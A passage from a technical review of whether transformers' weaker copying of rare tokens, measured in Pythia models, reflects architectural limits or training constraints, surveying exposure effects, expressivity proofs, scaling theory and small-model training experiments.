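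Niu and colleagues' cointegration test for gaps and distractors has a similar weakness. They take a stable relationship between the curves as a sign that the hard setting will not catch up, but it can catch up while the relationship stays the same. Suppose accuracy in the hard setting always equals 1.5 times accuracy in the easy one, minus 50 points. When the easy setting is at 80%, the hard one is at 70%. When the easy one reaches 90%, the hard one is at 85%, and at 100% the two are equal. Whether cointegrated curves converge depends on the multiplier, which the study does not report.

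### Exposure

A rare token's exposure, the number of times it has appeared in the training data so far, is smaller than a common token's by the same factor throughout training.

Suppose a common token makes up one in 10,000 tokens of the training text and a rare token makes up one in 10 million. By step 1,000, when copying first worked, Pythia had processed about 2.1 billion tokens. The common token would have appeared about 210,000 times and the rare one about 210 times. By the end of training, the counts would be 30 million and 30,000, so the rare token would have appeared a seventh as often as the common token had by step 1,000. More text with the same mix would raise both counts but keep their ratio at 1,000.

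Now suppose that nothing matters except exposure. Let the error rate on a token that has appeared *n* times be *A* · *n*^−*k*, for some constants *A* and *k*. A token with frequency *p* has appeared *pT* times after *T* tokens of training, so the gap between a rare token and a common one is

*g*(*T*) = *A* · (*p*_rare · *T*)^−*k* − *A* · (*p*_common · *T*)^−*k* = *A* · *T*^−*k* · (*p*_rare^−*k* − *p*_common^−*k*)

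The last bracket doesn't change during training, so the gap shrinks as *T*^−*k*. With *k* = 0.1, this is the slow decline from the earlier example, and the error rate on the rare token stays at about twice that on the common one at every checkpoint (1,000^0.1 is about 2).

This matters most for the evidence on model size. Every Pythia model was trained on the same text in the same order, so by any given step the smallest and largest models had seen a rare token equally often. If the gap depended only on exposure, and *A* and *k* did not vary with model size, the gap would be the same in every model. Niu and colleagues interpret equal gaps across sizes as a sign that the cause is more fundamental than scale, but a shortage of data on rare tokens would produce the same pattern.

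Those who forecast that the gap would persist have two replies. First, the observed gap narrowed fast until about step 20,000 and then flattened, which fits a decline towards a floor above zero better than a single power law with a small exponent. Second, even if exposure explained the whole gap, an exponent of 0.1 would make the forecast right in practice, because halving the gap would take 1,024 times as much text, or about 300 trillion tokens for a model like Pythia. But the cause would then be a training constraint, and developers could address it by making rare tokens appear more often in the data, without a larger model or a longer run.

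### What the index measures

The tokenizer index is an imperfect stand-in for frequency even in Pythia, whose tokenizer and models were both trained on the Pile. Byte pair encoding gives a low index to a fragment that mostly occurs inside one common word, but the fragment seldom occurs alone once the whole word has its own token. Bands of indices also mix whole words with fragments, digits and other scripts, in proportions that can change from band to band.

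In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a later study from the same laboratory, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) counted how often each token occurs in the Pile instead of using the index. They kept only tokens that are whole words in unaccented letters. For the copying test, they used lower-case words and gave each frequency band the same mix of word lengths. The pattern was five tokens long, with ten tokens between its two occurrences. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the rarest and most common of their four main bands.

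| Pythia model | Rarest band | Commonest band | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.1 | 67.0 | 36.9 |
| 160M | 92.9 | 96.9 | 4.0 |
| 410M | 98.2 | 99.1 | 0.9 |
| 1B | 97.6 | 99.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.4B | 95.9 | 99.4 | 3.5 |

Only the smallest model showed a statistically significant effect of frequency. The 160-million-parameter model got at least 92.9% in every band, compared with 48.5% on the earlier study's version of this setting. The choice of tokens, or some other detail of the prompts, evidently makes a large difference. Some of the decline along the index may therefore come from the kind of tokens in the later bands rather than their rarity.

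However, the study does not show that the frequency gap is an artefact. Its four bands span a roughly 150-fold range of frequency, and Bayat Makou and colleagues left the rarest words out of the main comparison because only 97 lower-case ones remained after filtering. The index bands extend much further, to vocabulary entries that may hardly have occurred in training. Each of the study's bands also had only three sets of prompts, which gives the significance test little power. In the largest model they tested, the error rate was 4.1% on the rarest band, about seven times the 0.6% on the most common.

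### Learning rate and ceilings

A falling learning rate can also flatten a curve, because smaller updates make everything the model does change more slowly. EleutherAI's published settings for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model lower the rate along a cosine curve from a peak of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to a tenth of that by the last step. By step 100,000 the rate had fallen to under a third of its peak, so the flatness of the last part of the curve is weak evidence of a limit. The decay can't explain why the plateau began, though, because the gap had already stopped narrowing much by step 20,000, when the rate was still above nine-tenths of its peak.

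Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and this can distort the gap between common and rare tokens. Once accuracy on common tokens is near 100%, any progress on rare tokens narrows the gap. A gap that stays flat at that point therefore means that accuracy on rare tokens has stopped improving, which makes the finding stronger. But the ceiling also makes the size of the gap depend on the scale. If accuracy on common and rare tokens rises from 99% and 90% to 99.9% and 99%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 0.9, but the model is still ten times as likely to fail on a rare token as on a common one. Both descriptions are correct, so a forecast that the gap will or will not close has to specify whether it means the difference in accuracy or the ratio of failure rates.

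In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scores such as accuracy and disappear under a continuous measure. Their argument explains some sudden jumps but not all, because the early jump in copying remained when Niu and colleagues switched to log probability.

That check covered only the early checkpoints. The plateau, from step 20,000 to the end, was measured only by accuracy. Log probability could show whether the probability of the correct rare token was still rising before the model ranked it first, and anyone could measure this from the saved checkpoints.

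### Comparing tokens at equal exposure

The most useful extra measurement would separate a token's exposure from its rarity. Pythia's design makes this possible because EleutherAI released the training text and tools that reconstruct the batch used at each step. The counting is also feasible, since Bayat Makou and colleagues did it for the Pile, and the researchers who built Pythia had already counted selected terms checkpoint by checkpoint.

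With such counts, one could plot copying accuracy against exposure instead of training step. A token that makes up one in 10 million tokens has appeared about 30,000 times by the end of Pythia's training. A token ten times as common reached that count at about step 14,300. If the final model copies the rare token less accurately than the step-14,300 model copied the more common one, exposure can't explain the difference, because the counts are equal and the final model has had ten times as much training overall, which should help it. That result would favour Niu and colleagues. If the rare token does as well or better, the result is harder to interpret, because the model's general improvement may have offset some other disadvantage.

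Changing the training data would give a clearer answer. Biderman and colleagues did this for another purpose in the Pythia paper. They resumed training four sizes of model from checkpoints saved 21 billion tokens before the end, using the same text with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones, and compared the results with the original models. Changing the last 7% of the text reduced gender stereotyping on their tests, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model it reversed the bias on one of them.

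The same method would work for copying. One could pick two matched sets of rare words, resume training from a checkpoint with one set appearing as often as common words do, and test both. If the model then copied the boosted words as well as common ones, lack of exposure would explain the gap, and the plateau would reflect the mix of the training text. If it still copied them less well after millions of appearances, that would be much stronger evidence of a deeper limit than any flat curve.

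## What proofs say transformers can and cannot do

Measurements on trained models show what particular weights do, while a proof can cover every possible setting of the weights. A proof can give weights that do a task, or show that no transformer of a given size could do it. A transformer can copy all tokens equally well, with no gap between common and rare ones, using weights simple enough to write down.

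### An induction head built by hand

A copying model should continue the prompt A B C A with B. Let the embeddings be A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), and let each position have two slots, one holding its own token and the other initially empty.

The single head in the first layer attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that position's token into the empty slot. It uses only positions, so it does the same thing whatever the tokens are.

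The head in the second layer uses the current position's own token as its query and the previous-token slot of every position as a key. For the last position, the query is A:

| Position | Own token | Previous token | Match with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | 1 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 |

Position 2 matches because its token came after an A. The head multiplies the match scores by a number, here called the sharpness, and then converts them into shares of attention. With a sharpness of 10, position 2 gets 99.99% of the attention. The head then copies the token at position 2, which is B, so B gets the highest logit.

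The same argument works for any set of tokens whose embeddings are distinct and have length one. The dot product of two vectors of length one is 1 if they are identical and less than 1 if they differ, so the matching position always scores highest, and a large enough sharpness gives it nearly all the attention. This doesn't depend on how often a token occurred in training, so a transformer can express copying that works equally well for every token. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) formally proves that two attention layers with one head each are enough. In its construction too, the first layer uses positions and the second uses similarity between tokens.

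### When embeddings lie close together

The same head can still fail on rare tokens if their embeddings are nearly alike. Suppose a prompt has one correct position, whose match is 1, and *m* distractors, whose match is *c*. With sharpness β, the correct position's share of the attention is

share = 1 / (1 + *m* · exp(−β(1 − *c*)))

In an example with invented numbers, there are 19 distractors and the sharpness is 10. If each distractor has a similarity of 0.1 to the correct token, the correct token gets 99.8% of the attention. If the similarity is 0.9, it gets 12.5%, and increasing the sharpness to 100 raises this to 99.9%.

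Training sets both the similarity and the sharpness, and it could easily set them worse for rare tokens. A token's input embedding changes mainly when the token occurs in the training text, so the embeddings of rare tokens get few adjustments and may stay close to one another. The head learns its sharpness mostly from common tokens. To give the correct position 99% of the attention, it needs a sharpness of about 8 when the similarity is 0.1 and about 75 when it is 0.9. If most of the tokens it is trained on are well separated, raising the sharpness much beyond 8 helps little.

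The largest Pythia model has enough dimensions to keep its embeddings apart. If one chose 50,000 directions at random in its 5,120-dimensional space, even the closest pair would probably have a similarity below 0.1. Each head compares tokens in a smaller space of 128 dimensions, where the closest pair would have a similarity of about 0.5, and a sharpness of 15 would be enough. Longer prompts add little difficulty, because the necessary sharpness grows only with the logarithm of the number of distractors.

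This shows that a model whose architecture can copy every token equally well could still have a gap like the one Niu and colleagues measured. It does not show that crowded embeddings caused the gap they measured. If crowding were the cause, the gap would be a limit of training.

### How much depth a task needs

In their proof that one layer can't do the induction task, Sanford and colleagues measure a transformer's size as the number of heads times the length of its vectors times the bits of precision in each number. The proof uses a communication puzzle in which Alice has a string of *k* bits and Bob has the number of one position in it. Alice may send Bob a single message, and Bob must then name the bit at that position. Since Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, her message must be at least *k* bits long.

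The puzzle becomes a prompt if a marker token precedes each of Alice's bits. The marker before the bit Bob needs is a question mark, and the prompt ends with another question mark. An induction head would output that bit. But in a single layer, the last position's attention to a bit can't depend on the marker in front of it. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of all the bits without knowing Bob's position, and send the total in a message whose length is proportional to the transformer's size. The size must then grow in proportion to the prompt's length. A second layer solves this problem, because the first layer can record at each position which token came before it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that similar arguments show one layer of fixed size can't check whether brackets balance.

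This bound describes growth and is very loose for real models. A single layer with the largest Pythia model's 40 heads, vectors of 5,120 numbers and 16-bit precision has a size of about 3.3 million by this measure. Pythia accepts at most 2,048 tokens, so the theorem doesn't rule out even a one-layer model of that width, and the actual model has 36 layers.

Matching a single token is not enough if several different tokens followed it earlier in the context. A more selective head matches the last *k* tokens. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each can do this for any *k*. The first head blends the preceding *k* tokens into one vector, with weights 1, 3, 9 and so on, so that the same tokens in a different order give a different blend. The feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, then builds the corresponding blend for the current context,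 and the second head attends to earlier positions with the same blend.

The construction is far from practical for a language model. Its vectors need 6*S* + 3 numbers for a vocabulary of *S* tokens, or about 300,000 for Pythia's. It may also need very high sharpness. Two three-token contexts that differ in one token can have a similarity of 0.989, and separating the right context from 19 such distractors takes a sharpness of nearly 700. For ten-token contexts, it takes over three billion. Other weights may do the same job with shorter vectors or lower sharpness.

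Harder versions of the induction task need more than two layers. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the previous "a" was followed by "b", so an ordinary induction head answers "b". A second hop goes from that "b" to the "b" before it and returns the letter that followed, "c". Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers are enough for *k* hops, with one head per layer. An added layer can double the number of hops, because if every position already has a record of where *j* hops lead, one more look-up gives the result of 2*j* hops. Six layers are therefore enough for sixteen hops. Small transformers that they trained on the task showed a threshold at the same depth.

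They also proved that the depth must grow with log *k*, under several assumptions:

- The number of heads times the vector length is smaller than *k* by some fixed power.
- The number of hops grows as a power of the prompt length, up to its square root.
- The precision of each number grows only with the logarithm of the prompt length.
- The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture holds. It concerns computers with limited memory that exchange messages in rounds, and states that they need on the order of log *N* rounds to tell one ring of *N* points from two rings of *N*/2.

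*Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) calls the connection between transformers and such computers "very coarse" and raises the possibility that transformers are strictly more powerful. The lower bound partly allows for this by assuming that the conjecture holds even when the number of computers grows with the square of the prompt length.

Neither bound explains the weaknesses in Pythia. Copying takes one hop, even with a gap in the pattern, and by the formula 36 layers would be enough for more than 30 billion hops. Depth might still matter in practice if a model uses many of its layers for other things, but these theorems don't cover that case.

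### Prompts longer than those in training

A transformer that does a task on inputs of one length may use a method that fails on longer ones. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) worked out when this happens for an idealised learner. For each length *n*, the learner picks a transformer with nearly the lowest penalty among all those that have room for *n* positions and give the right output on every input up to length *n*/2. The penalty rises with the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and any attention between distant positions that depends on position alone.

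Huang and colleagues proved that this learner eventually gets all inputs up to length *n* right, with a penalty that stays bounded, if and only if one fixed algorithm computes the task at every length. That algorithm may look at nearby positions and use a repeating pattern such as every third position, but it may not use positions in any other way.

They extended C-RASP, a small programming language, to find out which tasks qualify. A C-RASP program can check which token is at a position, count the earlier positions that have some property, add or subtract counts, and compare them. To test whether a text contains "ab", for example, a program marks each "b" that comes right after an "a", counts the marks, and accepts the text if there is at least one. The idealised learner length-generalises on any task that has such a program. C-RASP has no program for parity, the question of whether a string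 contains an even number of ones.

The induction task qualifies, and so does copying a string in which every token is different, since an induction head can do it. Copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length do not qualify. In tasks that qualify, the first half of an input can affect the second half only through a summary whose size grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but copying an arbitrary string requires the whole first half. When tokens repeat, looking up what followed the current token last time can give the wrong next token, so the model would have to keep track of its exact place in the string.

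Almost all the sequences in Niu and colleagues' copying test are of the easy kind, with no repeated tokens. Ten tokens drawn independently from a band of 1,000 include a repeat only about 4% of the time. That share is the same in every band, so repeats can't explain why accuracy fell as the index rose.

Trained transformers behave much as the theory predicts. Huang and colleagues found programs for 13 of 17 simple formal languages and proved that none exists for the other four. Models trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to strings of 150 on the 13 languages with programs, but failed to do so on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same split with training up to length 200 and tests up to 500, and *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) applies the framework to pretrained language models.

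The guarantee makes the strong assumption that the learner knows every right output at the training lengths and fits them all perfectly, and ordinary training doesn't minimise this penalty. The theorem guarantees success once *n* is large enough but gives no threshold. It also covers only transformers with a learned vector for each position or with no position information. Pythia uses rotary encodings, which build relative distance into the attention scores. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) infer from a result they cite in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that the same failures should occur with these encodings.

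A failure to copy long, repetitive strings is hard to attribute to either the architecture or the training. For any fixed length, some transformer can copy such strings. More examples of the same lengths would never teach this kind of learner a method that works at all lengths, but training on longer prompts would extend the range of lengths it can copy.

### Which resource sets the floor

In their forecast, Niu and colleagues treat scale as two quantities, parameters and training steps. In-context regression is simple enough for a theory to separate more quantities. Each prompt contains pairs of an input *x* and an answer *y*, where *y* is a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model must work them out from the examples to answer for a new *x*.

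Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analysed transformers with linear attention, which leaves out the exponential and the normalisation. On this task, a model with *L* layers ends up imitating *L* steps of gradient descent. Each layer improves a guess at the hidden weights by reducing the error on the examples in the prompt, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Its error is approximately

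error ≈ *c*ₜ · *t*^(−*a*/(2+*a*)) + *c*_N · *N*^(−*ab*) + *c*_L · *L*^(−*a*) + *c*_P · *P*^(−*ab*)

Here *t* is the number of training steps, *N* is the width (the length of the model's vectors), *L* is the number of layers, *P* is the number of examples in the prompt, and the *c*'s are constants. The exponents depend on the data. A larger *b* means that the inputs vary mostly along a few directions, and a larger *a* means that the answer depends less on the minor directions.

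Because the four terms add up, each resource sets a floor that the others can't lower. For example, we can set *a* and all the constants to 1 and *b* to 1.5, and start with a million training steps, a width of 100, ten layers and 100 examples.

| Change | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.112 |
| 1,000 times as many training steps | 0.103 |
| 10 times the width | 0.111 |
| 10 times as many examples in the prompt | 0.111 |
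| Twice as many layers | 0.062 |

In this setting depth is the bottleneck. With longer training alone the error levels off, but doubling the number of layers would nearly halve it. Someone who varied only the training time might mistake this limit for an inherent one. With other starting values, width or the number of examples would be the bottleneck. For a fixed computing budget, the best number of layers grows as *N*^*b*, so the ideal shape of the model depends on the data.

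Models in a scaling suite may not grow equally in all these resources. Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model has 29 times as many parameters as the 410-million one but only 1.5 times as many layers (36 against 24). A gap that depended mainly on depth would shrink far less between these models than the growth in parameters suggests. There is no evidence that the copying gap depends mainly on depth, but plotting it against parameter count is a weak test of whether it does.

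The minimum depth given by the formula above applies only when the statistics of the inputs vary between training prompts. If they are the same in every prompt, the model can memorise them during training. A single layer then reaches zero error when the prompt is long enough, and extra layers help only with short prompts.

The memorised solution is brittle. Bordelon and colleagues calculated its error after the input statistics change, and found that the error grows with the size of the change at every depth. For a single direction, the remaining error is proportional to (1 − *r*)^(2*L*), where *r* is the new variance divided by the old and *L* is the number of layers. If the variance more than doubles, adding layers makes the error larger. Varied training data produce a general method that needs depth. The shallow method learned from uniform data fails on other kinds of data, which tests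 on data like the training data would not reveal.

These results are exact only for linear regression with linear attention, and the power laws hold when the other three resources are very large. Bordelon and colleagues also trained models with ordinary attention and found that depth still helped. The theory does not predict a floor for copying random words, but it shows how a plateau in performance can mislead when only one resource grows.

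### Too little information in the prompt

The term for the number of examples reflects a limit that neither the architecture nor training can remove. Suppose the task is parity on two secret positions of a ten-digit binary string, where the answer is 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they agree. There are 45 possible pairs of positions. Each example's answer has two possible values, so five examples can distinguish at most 32 pairs, and at least six are needed to identify the right pair with certainty.

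A model may need more than the minimum number of examples in its prompt if the possible tasks resemble each other. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks made of *T* steps, each with *D* possible versions. It proves that a suitable learner can identify an unseen task with 98% probability after training on about *D* · ln(100*DT*) randomly chosen tasks, given enough data on each. The number of examples the learner needs in the prompt is inversely proportional to *c*², where *c* measures how different the two most similar versions of a step are, on a scale from 0 to 1.

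With six steps and ten versions of each, there are a million tasks. Training on 87 of them is enough if the prompt contains 136 examples for *c* = 0.4, or 2,173 for *c* = 0.1. A better learner might need fewer tasks or examples.

Examples that resemble one another also add less information. For a simplified linear-attention model, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, derived an effective context length:

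ℓ_eff = ℓ · (1 + ρ) / (*k*₂ + ρ)

Here ℓ is the number of examples, ρ is the amount of noise in the answers, and *k*₂ measures how strongly the examples correlate, with 1 meaning they are independent. With ρ at 0.5 and *k*₂ at 4, a prompt of 100 examples is as useful as about 33 independent ones. The formula holds when the correlations are weak and the question is uncorrelated with the examples. When the question correlates with them, the error falls, and ordinary attention benefits more than linear attention.

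This may explain some of the copying scores in the Pythia study. When the pattern is a single token, one repeated token is the only evidence that the text is repeating itself, and it is weak evidence. A model that gives another continuation the highest probability may be making a reasonable guess, so its failure would not show a defect in copying.

### Writing down intermediate steps

A single pass through a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve using gates that take a majority vote. This class probably doesn't include working out whether a long logical formula is true. When transformers can write down intermediate steps, some can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough steps.

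Written steps can also replace layers. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs at least *k* written steps to make *k* hops, unless its size grows roughly in proportion to the prompt length. Below that size, a single layer needs at least 16 written steps to make 16 hops, which six layers can make with none.

Those results concern what a transformer can do with some choice of weights. Kraus and colleagues asked what transformers can do if their method must also work on longer problems than those in training, using the idealised learner of Huang and colleagues. Under that requirement, and with a fixed vocabulary, writing out steps no longer lets transformers solve problems outside TC⁰. Kraus and colleagues proved that the learner fails on such a problem at some greater length, however long its training examples are.

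The two obstacles they identified are copying arbitrary strings, which fails for the reason above, and finding the latest of several values the model wrote for the same item.

Their remedy changes the format of the steps. Each item gets its own signpost token, which occurs nowhere else, so the model can find the item by matching. The model also records changes, for example "from 0 to 1", instead of values. It can then find an item's current value by comparing how often the item changed to each value and away from it, without having to find the latest entry. With these two modifications, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any computer program at any length, provided the supply of signposts grows with the problem. In their experiments, the same modifications improved length generalisation in small transformers and the answers of pretrained language models.

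The guarantee for signposts depends on the strong assumption that the learner considers only transformers that treat signposts alike, except for how far apart they are in a numbered list. The guarantee also uses an extension of C-RASP in which a program can test whether two signposts are the same without having memorised either one. Niu and colleagues' results suggest that language models do not treat tokens so evenly, and a rare signpost may be harder to match than a common one. The theorem excludes this weakness by assumption, although it is the one in dispute.

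### Whether training finds these weights

Some of the proofs cover training as well as expression, but in much simpler settings than a language model. *What One Cannot, Two Can* warns that a construction "does not guarantee" that gradient descent will find it, then gives a proof about training for the ordinary induction head. The proof fixes most of the transformer at its ideal values and trains only the scores that determine where the first head looks and the sharpness of the second head, one after the other. Under those conditions, gradient descent comes close to the best possible predictions when the sequences are long.

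The theorem also assumes training sequences in which every token has the same average chance of coming next, so it can't show how a thousandfold difference in token frequency would affect the sharpness. The proof gives each token a separate dimension, so the embeddings can't crowd together.

A learner can fit its training data perfectly without that fit determining its answers on unseen inputs. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a learner can represent every function on a set of points. The correct function moves each point one place around a circle, and the training data leave out one point. A learner that fits the rest perfectly may still send the missing point anywhere.

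Now suppose the learner must produce its answer by applying a single function several times. With three points and four applications, only the correct function fits the two points in the training data. One wrong candidate sends the third point back to the second, so those two points swap. But any function that permutes two points returns both to their starting places after four applications, so it can't produce a swap. The other wrong candidate leaves the third point where it is, so two points go to the same place. Repeated application can't do this to points that are already on a cycle.

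The repetition made the learner less flexible, which helped it generalise. Xue and colleagues found a similar effect in real training, where language models that could write longer reasoning kept improving on unfamiliar topics after their scores on familiar ones had levelled off.

Abedsoltan and colleagues' parity experiments show that a transformer can fail to generalise on a task even when it is able to express the solution. Transformers can easily compare two digits, but without written steps, the models stayed close to chance on pairs of positions they had not trained on, no matter how many other pairs they had seen. With written steps, they were nearly perfect. The choice of training tasks also mattered, since an unlucky enough selection could make the method fail even if it included nearly all the tasks.

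Language models and small transformers do learn induction heads in training. In small transformers, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) links a sudden drop in error to the formation of these heads. Only training runs can show whether ordinary pretraining also produces weights that copy rare tokens as accurately as common ones, because that depends on data and optimisation.

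## Small transformers trained from scratch

A researcher training a small transformer can choose the data, the model size and the length of training, then change one of these and train again. A run can take as little as three or four hours on a single chip.

Early experiments suggested that in-context learning depends on the training data. In 2022, Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained small transformers to label images using labelled examples in the prompt. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) summarises the results. The models relied more on the prompt and less on memorised labels when similar images came in clusters, when images within a class varied, and when classes did not keep a fixed label. They became good at both using the prompt and recalling memorised labels only when a few classes were very common and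 many were rare.

In 2023, Raventós and colleagues showed that the number of different training tasks affects whether a transformer learns a method that works on new ones. That year, Singh and colleagues showed that in-context learning can fade if training continues. Later experiments explain both effects.

### Recalling a task or working it out

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, reproduced both effects with one task. The task used Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten symbols and was defined by a ten-by-ten table of probabilities. Park and colleagues generated between 4 and 2,048 random tables and trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 symbols, each produced by one of the tables. They then tested the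 models on new sequences, some from the training tables and some from tables not used in training.

A model can predict the next symbol by counting what followed the current symbol earlier in the prompt, much as an induction head does. If the current symbol is *i*, the estimate for symbol *j* is

P(*j* comes next) = (1 + *n*ᵢⱼ) / (10 + *n*ᵢ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of times *i* has already appeared with something after it, and *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of those times that *j* came next. Counting works for any table. The model can also use the prompt to recognise which training table produced the sequence and then recall that table from its weights, but this fails when the table is new.

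After 839 training steps, models trained on more than 64 tables predicted new tables almost as well as familiar ones. Models trained on fewer tables did well only on familiar ones.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* that, in a simpler setting, such a threshold came from the speed of learning rather than from a small model running out of room to memorise. They gave each of *K* random items a random label. A prompt contained 100 labelled items and ended with a copy of one of them without its label, so the model could either remember the label or look it up in the prompt. The model had one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. It memorised the labels when *K* was far below 10,000 and used the prompt when *K* was far above it. Near 10,000, most runs did one or the other rather than a mixture,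 depending only on their random starting weights.

In a simplified version of this network, the attention layer learns to find the matching item by raising its sharpness β at the rate

dβ/d*t* = (*c* / *N*) · *w* · e^β

*N* is the number of examples in the prompt, *w* measures how strongly the label that the attention layer finds affects the answer, and *c* is the average probability that the feed-forward network alone still gives to the wrong label. Because β and *w* start near zero, progress is slow at first and then speeds up sharply.

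Meanwhile, the feed-forward network memorises the labels. Its predictions start at chance, so *c* is 0.5. Once it gives the right labels a probability of 98%, *c* is 0.02 and the attention layer learns 25 times more slowly. If the feed-forward network finishes memorising first, no error remains for the attention layer to learn from. A larger set of items takes longer to memorise, which gives the attention layer time to learn to use the prompt. Nguyen and Reddy add that capacity can be the deciding factor in other architectures.

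### Why longer training can undo in-context learning

Longer training can make in-context generalisation worse, so too little training cannot be the only problem. When Park and colleagues trained on 128 tables, the error on new tables dropped suddenly at about step 600 and later began to rise again, while the error on familiar tables did not rise.

The reason is that recall predicts the training data better than counting does. Suppose the current symbol has appeared twice before, both times followed by symbol 7. Counting gives symbol 7 a probability of (1 + 2)/(10 + 2), or 25%, even if the true figure is 80%. A model that has recognised the table can give the true figure. Recognising one table among 128 takes about half a dozen symbols on average. It requires 7 bits of evidence, and each step of a sequence supplies about 1.3 bits for the right table over a wrong one when tables are drawn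 evenly from all the possible ones. To estimate a whole table by counting, a model would need to see each of the ten symbols many times.

Gradient descent therefore keeps moving the model towards recall throughout training, which does harm only on new tables. Park and colleagues checked this explanation by describing each model's predictions as a weighted mix of counting and recall, with one version of each based on pairs of symbols and another based only on how common each symbol is. They fitted the weights on familiar tables alone, and the mix then predicted how the error on new tables would fall and rise.

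In Nguyen and Reddy's network, the ability disappeared only under a regularisation penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training. When this penalty was heavier on the attention layer than on the feed-forward network, accuracy on new items gradually fell to chance. By then the network had memorised the training labels, so keeping the attention weights large no longer reduced its error enough to offset the penalty.

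In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on ten-symbol Markov chains and found evidence of two thresholds.

| Number of training tables | After moderate training | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | Recall | Recall |
| Between the thresholds | Counting | Recall |
| Above the upper threshold | Counting | Counting |

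Learning speed sets the lower threshold, as in Nguyen and Reddy's network. The upper threshold appears to depend on how many tables the model can store and tell apart. Between the two thresholds, the model counts for longer as the number of tables approaches the upper one, with the duration growing roughly as the inverse square of the distance to it. The best amount of training for in-context generalisation thus depends on how varied the data are.

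A larger model can also need more varied data. When Park and colleagues made the embeddings four times as long, the number of tables a model needed to learn to count rose sixteenfold, to 1,024. They conclude that the larger model learned to recall tables relatively faster. They also note that Kirsch and colleagues reported the opposite effect of width in 2022, so the direction may depend on the setup.

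These experiments partly support Niu and colleagues, since neither longer training nor a larger model reliably improved in-context generalisation. But the cause was a training constraint, and more varied tasks removed it without any change to the architecture. (Resetting the embeddings during training, so that memorised facts about them lose their value, is another way to discourage recall.)

### How varied the training tasks must be

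Even a large set of training tasks may be too narrow if the tasks are all similar. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how much the training tasks differed. Their transformers saw 50 examples of a linear function of ten inputs. The function's ten weights formed a vector of length one, so each task was a point on a sphere. Goddard and colleagues trained each model only on points within a certain angle of a fixed one, then tested it on points all over the sphere.

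Models trained on angles of up to roughly 120° did well only on the directions they had trained on. Models trained on wider ranges had low error in every direction, even 175° from the centre of the training region. Adding noise to the answers raised the threshold to about 135°.

In ten dimensions, a limit of 120° includes about 94% of the sphere, so the models that generalised had trained on nearly every direction. The threshold was still about 120° in three dimensions, where that angle includes only 75% of the sphere, so it does not depend on the share of the sphere included. It was also the same for models with two, three and ten layers, so extra depth did not make up for narrow training data in this task.

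The models above the threshold generalised further than their training data required. An ideal statistician who knew exactly which directions occurred in training would always choose an answer from among them, and so would fail on the rest of the sphere. The models trained on narrow ranges behaved more like this statistician. With only a few examples in the prompt, they beat ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, on familiar directions, because training had roughly narrowed down the possible answers. As with recall, what they learned from the training tasks helped on familiar tasks but hurt on new ones.

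Goddard and colleagues cite two studies with worse results. Hill and colleagues (2025) found that transformers fail on directions at right angles to all the training directions. Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) found that transformers largely fail when the relation between inputs and answers is of a new kind, even after varied training.

In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced failures of this second sort with a small change to the training data. They compared two models of the GPT-2 type. One trained on multiples of sin *x*, cos *x*, sin 2*x*, cos 2*x* and sin 3*x*. The other trained on multiples of the first four and on weighted sums of sin *x* and sin 2*x*, with the same number of samples. Both models learned the single functions almost perfectly. On six combinations that neither had trained on, the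 average squared error after 30 to 40 examples was 0.051 for the first model and 0.0017 for the second.

Products of functions were harder, and including a single combination in the training data helped less. None of the models trained on sin *x* · cos 2*x*. The squared error on this product was 0.023 for a model that trained on no products, 0.0076 after training on one kind of product, 0.0066 after two and 0.0022 after four. Zhang and colleagues kept the total number of samples and training steps fixed, so the improvement came from the mix of functions in the training data.

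### Regression outside the training range

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, argue that the limits come from the architecture. They trained 12-layer transformers to predict the value of a polynomial at a new point from examples in the prompt. The examples contained no noise, so two determine a straight line, three a quadratic, and so on. In training, all inputs and coefficients lay between −1 and 1.

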